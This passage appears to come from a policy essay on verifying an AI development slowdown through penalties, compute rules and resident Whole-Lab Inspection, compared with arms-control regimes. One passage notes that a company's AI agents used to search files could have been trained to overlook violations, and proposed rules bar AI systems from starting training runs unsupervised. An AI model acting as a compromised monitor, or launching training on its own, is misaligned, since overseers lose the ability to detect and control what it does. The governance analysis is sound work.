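Penalties could make up for some of this weakness. As a start, Dean and Larsen would put the disclosures under SB 53, California's law on advanced AI, which allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic's compute cost about $2 million an hour in the first half of 2026, so the maximum fine would equal half an hour of its compute spending. Dean and Larsen want to move the disclosures into financial reports, or under a stricter law, as soon as possible. Chief executives and boards would then have a strong personal interest in checking their own staff. Under a treaty, penalties work only if the government wants the truth to come out, since a state that had ordered a company to cheat would be unlikely to prosecute it.

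### Which work counts as capabilities research

Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety, though they admit that they have no crisp definition. Under their rule, training a model to notice its own mistakes would count. A team may call this safety research because it makes the model more reliable, but it also helps the model solve more problems.

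*How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) sets three conditions for a good definition of the term. Limiting the activities it covers must slow AI progress substantially, the limit must still work when companies relabel their work, and experts must mostly agree on how to apply the definition. Counting everything an AI company does would meet all three. Westover and Sheffield still exclude some work so that companies can use the remaining compute for safety and for serving outside customers, which spreads power and information more widely. In doubtful cases, they would rather count too much than too little.

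One drawback is that a safety team whose experiments count as capabilities research has to compete with everyone else for the same 15 percent. Westover and Sheffield also treat work that needs little compute as negligible, which makes auditing easier but is risky if a small experiment leads to a much better algorithm.

Other rules would partly avoid the argument over definitions. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests that companies devote at least 70 percent of their compute to outside customers and 25 percent to safety research that they publish in full, with few exceptions. Auditors would check whether the company had published the code and results, without having to judge the purpose of the work. A company would gain little from passing off capabilities research as safety research if its rivals could read it the same week. In an agreement between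 states, however, publication would also give any such advance to the other side.

Another option is a deployment lag, which would let a company use only older models, perhaps nine months old, for AI research. An auditor could check which model each job used, though Lifland points out that companies might still get research done by newer models that they or others sell to the public. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge a cap about as good as a lag or slightly better, and would prefer both.

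### Inspectors inside the laboratory

Choussat and Khoja's plan, Whole-Lab Inspection, would give inspectors much more information than a log. American and Chinese inspectors would read the messages, work logs, code and chip records of the other country's AI companies. They could also enter offices and data centres and question employees, but would have no power to change anything. Choussat and Khoja compare this access to what a company's chief information security officer can see.

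Much of what inspectors would need already exists. Choussat and Khoja write that most AI companies record their employees' screens and keystrokes, partly to produce training data, and keep logs of their experiments. An inspector could start with the jobs that use the most compute, ask the engineers what each job is for, and check their answers against the code and internal messages.

Inspectors could enforce rules that no sensor can check, such as a limit on how long AI agents may work unsupervised or a ban on AI systems starting training runs by themselves. They could also restrict further training of existing models to approved subjects such as medicine. Choussat and Khoja conclude that a slowdown requires political will but no new technology. David (in Somerville) also relies on inspectors but expects shutdowns rather than a slowdown. The two views differ over whether inspectors can supervise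 a data centre while it is running.

Resident foreign inspectors could probably detect a large secret project, because hundreds of people would have to keep their code, messages and explanations consistent, and the inspectors could question any of them. Small diversions of compute would be much easier to hide. The inspectors would also depend on records produced by the party under suspicion, and AI has made it easy to write thousands of plausible messages about research that never took place.

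No inspector could read everything, so Choussat and Khoja propose having AI agents search the files for possible violations. The agents could be the company's own or outside ones that the inspectors trust. The company's agents could have been trained to overlook certain violations. Outside agents would have to run inside the company on hardware that both sides accept, or the company's files would have to leave the building.

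The first trial may take place within one country. Anthropic plans to admit evaluators from several independent organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed making embedded evaluators with employee-like access part of US law (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). The evaluators could find out how complete the company's logs are and how long it takes to understand a project. But the company would have invited them, so the trial would not show how well inspectors cope with a hostile host.

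### What earlier inspectors could see

Choussat and Khoja compare their inspectors to the Americans and Russians who counted warheads at each other's bases. Those inspectors saw far less:

| Regime | Notice | What inspectors see | What the host may conceal |
|---|---|---|---|
| New START, the last US-Russian nuclear treaty | At least 32 hours before arrival; inspectors name the base after landing | How many warheads a missile of their choice carries | The warheads themselves, under covers |
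| Routine IAEA inspections | 24 hours or a week, depending on the material; some without notice | Accounts of nuclear material, and the material itself | Unrelated commercial and technical secrets |
| Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention | At least 12 hours before arrival, then up to 108 hours before entry | Buildings, records and samples relevant to the accusation | Private papers, covered equipment, the contents of computers |
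| Whole-Lab Inspection | None for resident inspectors | Staff, messages, code, work logs and chips | Almost nothing |

START inspectors could count covered warheads without learning how to build them. AI inspectors could not avoid sensitive information in the same way, because the code they would read to confirm that a training run was legal would also let a competitor repeat it. The chemical weapons treaty allows the host to log off its computers before inspectors enter a room, but inspectors at an AI company would need to examine those computers.

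### Trade secrets and spies

Choussat and Khoja reply that the secrets are leaking anyway. Engineers change employers, publish their research and discuss breakthroughs in company chat channels, and foreign states can bribe insiders or break into networks. In their view, if a country raced ahead, its rival would soon learn its methods even without inspectors.

They are probably right that AI companies could not keep out a determined state for long. But a thief gets fragments, often late and with some risk of arrest, whereas an inspector could legally read the whole code base on the first day. The leading side, currently the United States, would lose more from inspections. This matters less while the slowdown holds, but if it broke down, a trailing country whose inspectors had already reported the leader's methods would need much less than the 12 months in Gan's example to overtake it.

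Inspectors could also help with sabotage. An inspector who sees what a security chief sees would know where the defences are weak, and could tell hackers at home how to reach the model weights. Choussat and Khoja themselves suggest that a state could respond to a refusal of inspections by poisoning training data or attacking GPUs. An inspector's knowledge would make both kinds of sabotage easier.

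The host could let inspectors read files only on its own machines, forbid them from taking notes out, and reject individual inspectors, as states can with IAEA inspectors. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors live on site with limited contact with home, which would delay leaks further. But some of the most valuable secrets in AI research are ideas that fit in one sentence, and none of these rules would do much to protect them.

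When an audit addresses a narrow question, technology can protect both sides' confidential information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for rigorous outside assessments of safety and security at leading AI companies. AVERI, a US non-profit that promotes such audits, has tested Google's Gemini without showing Google the test questions or seeing the model's weights. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), both sides first approved the code. The encrypted questions and weights then entered a trusted execution environment at Google, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the results. Google received a confidential report, and AVERI published no safety score.

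A similar arrangement could let inspectors search a company's messages for signs of a forbidden project without reading them all. Inspectors would still have to check that the company had supplied every message, and someone would have to read any that the search found suspicious.

### How much notice is too much

Arms inspectors can give notice because the things they look for are hard to move. Under New START, once inspectors named a base, the host had an hour to stop missiles and other inspected items from leaving. In challenge inspections for chemical weapons, the team can watch the exits while it waits to enter.

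An AI company could do much more in an hour, which is long enough to send a large model's checkpoint abroad and delete the local copy. Inspectors who are counting chips can still give a day or two of notice, since nobody can remove 10,000 chips overnight undetected. For software, the equivalent of the START freeze would be a permanent ban on deleting logs, with copies sent to storage that the company cannot alter.

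Another solution is for inspectors to live on site. After the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years and watched every truck that left, as Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari describe in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The inspectors monitored the exit but did not examine the factory's files, so their work was closer to recording traffic on a data centre's outside cables than to Whole-Lab Inspection.

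Nuclear accounting may be an even better model for compute audits. IAEA inspectors compare the material recorded in a plant's books with the amount they measure, and call the difference "material unaccounted for". This method works less well at big plants. If a plant handles eight tonnes of plutonium a year, a measurement error of 1 percent is 80 kilograms, ten times the amount that the IAEA treats as sufficient for a bomb. The agency therefore also uses cameras and seals, which can reveal that someone has moved material even if the books balance. A compute auditor with a 6 percent error would need similar measures, such as seals on racks that are supposed to be idle.

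### How many inspectors, and at what pay

Resident inspection of AI companies would take far more people than chemical weapons or nuclear inspections do. The chemical weapons inspectorate has around 100 inspectors. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, or a little over two per facility, which is enough for material that stays in place under a camera. If each country admitted 30 inspectors, as at Votkinsk, to each of 50 sites, counting offices and large data centres, it would host 1,500 foreign inspectors.

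Inspectors who judge the purpose of an experiment have to understand machine learning, unlike guards at a data centre's gate. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, whereas senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. If 500 of the 1,500 inspectors had to be experts paid $1 million each, they would cost $500 million a year. Governments could afford that, since it is less than 3 percent of what Anthropic alone would spend on compute in a year at its rate for the first half of 2026.

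Finding the people would be harder. Five hundred experts would equal a tenth of the technical staff that Scher and colleagues attribute to the top AI companies. Many would come from competitors of the companies they inspected and might want to go back. Barring them from returning for a year or two would protect the inspected companies' secrets but make recruitment harder. The chemical weapons inspectorate already loses experience because its staff must leave after seven years.

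Inspectors' knowledge would also go out of date. The inspection procedures of the chemical weapons treaty, in force since 1997, still largely work because the weapons have hardly changed. Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect AI capabilities to change every 6 to 24 months, so an inspector who served seven years would see between 3 and 14 such changes. The inspectorate would need the power to revise its methods without new negotiations. If every revision needed the consent of both the United States and China, either could make the inspections obsolete by delaying its consent.

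Who employs the inspectors matters too. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 verification arrangements in 33 treaties. In bilateral treaties, the parties inspected each other in 95 percent of cases, as they would under Whole-Lab Inspection. Multilateral treaties used inspectors from an international body in 47 percent of cases. For a wider AI treaty, Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend a new organisation that relies mainly on continuous remote monitoring and sends inspectors when something looks wrong. It is harder for a state to dismiss such a body's findings as politically motivated. Its staff would still be citizens of particular countries, but they would have less reason than a rival government's inspectors to pass on what they learn.

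### Work outside the inspected companies

Even perfect inspection of the leading AI companies would probably miss most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta together probably used less than half. Their combined share may be larger now, because OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the rest of the world.

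Choussat and Khoja propose looking for hidden projects with chipmakers' sales records, satellite images and electricity data. The uncertainty in Huawei's sales figures suggests this would be less straightforward than they expect. The United States and China are also very unlikely to let each other's inspectors read a military laboratory's messages, so a government could move its most sensitive work to such a laboratory, along with engineers from the inspected companies.

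Inspectors would then need access to undeclared sites. Under past treaties, states have not used formal challenge inspections when the suspected state had a powerful ally. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that an anomaly in the monitoring data should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation. The trigger would have to produce very few false alarms. Suppose a treaty monitored 1,000 sites and allowed 20 such inspections a year, the number in the MIRI draft. One false alarm per compliant site every 50 years would be enough to use up the quota.
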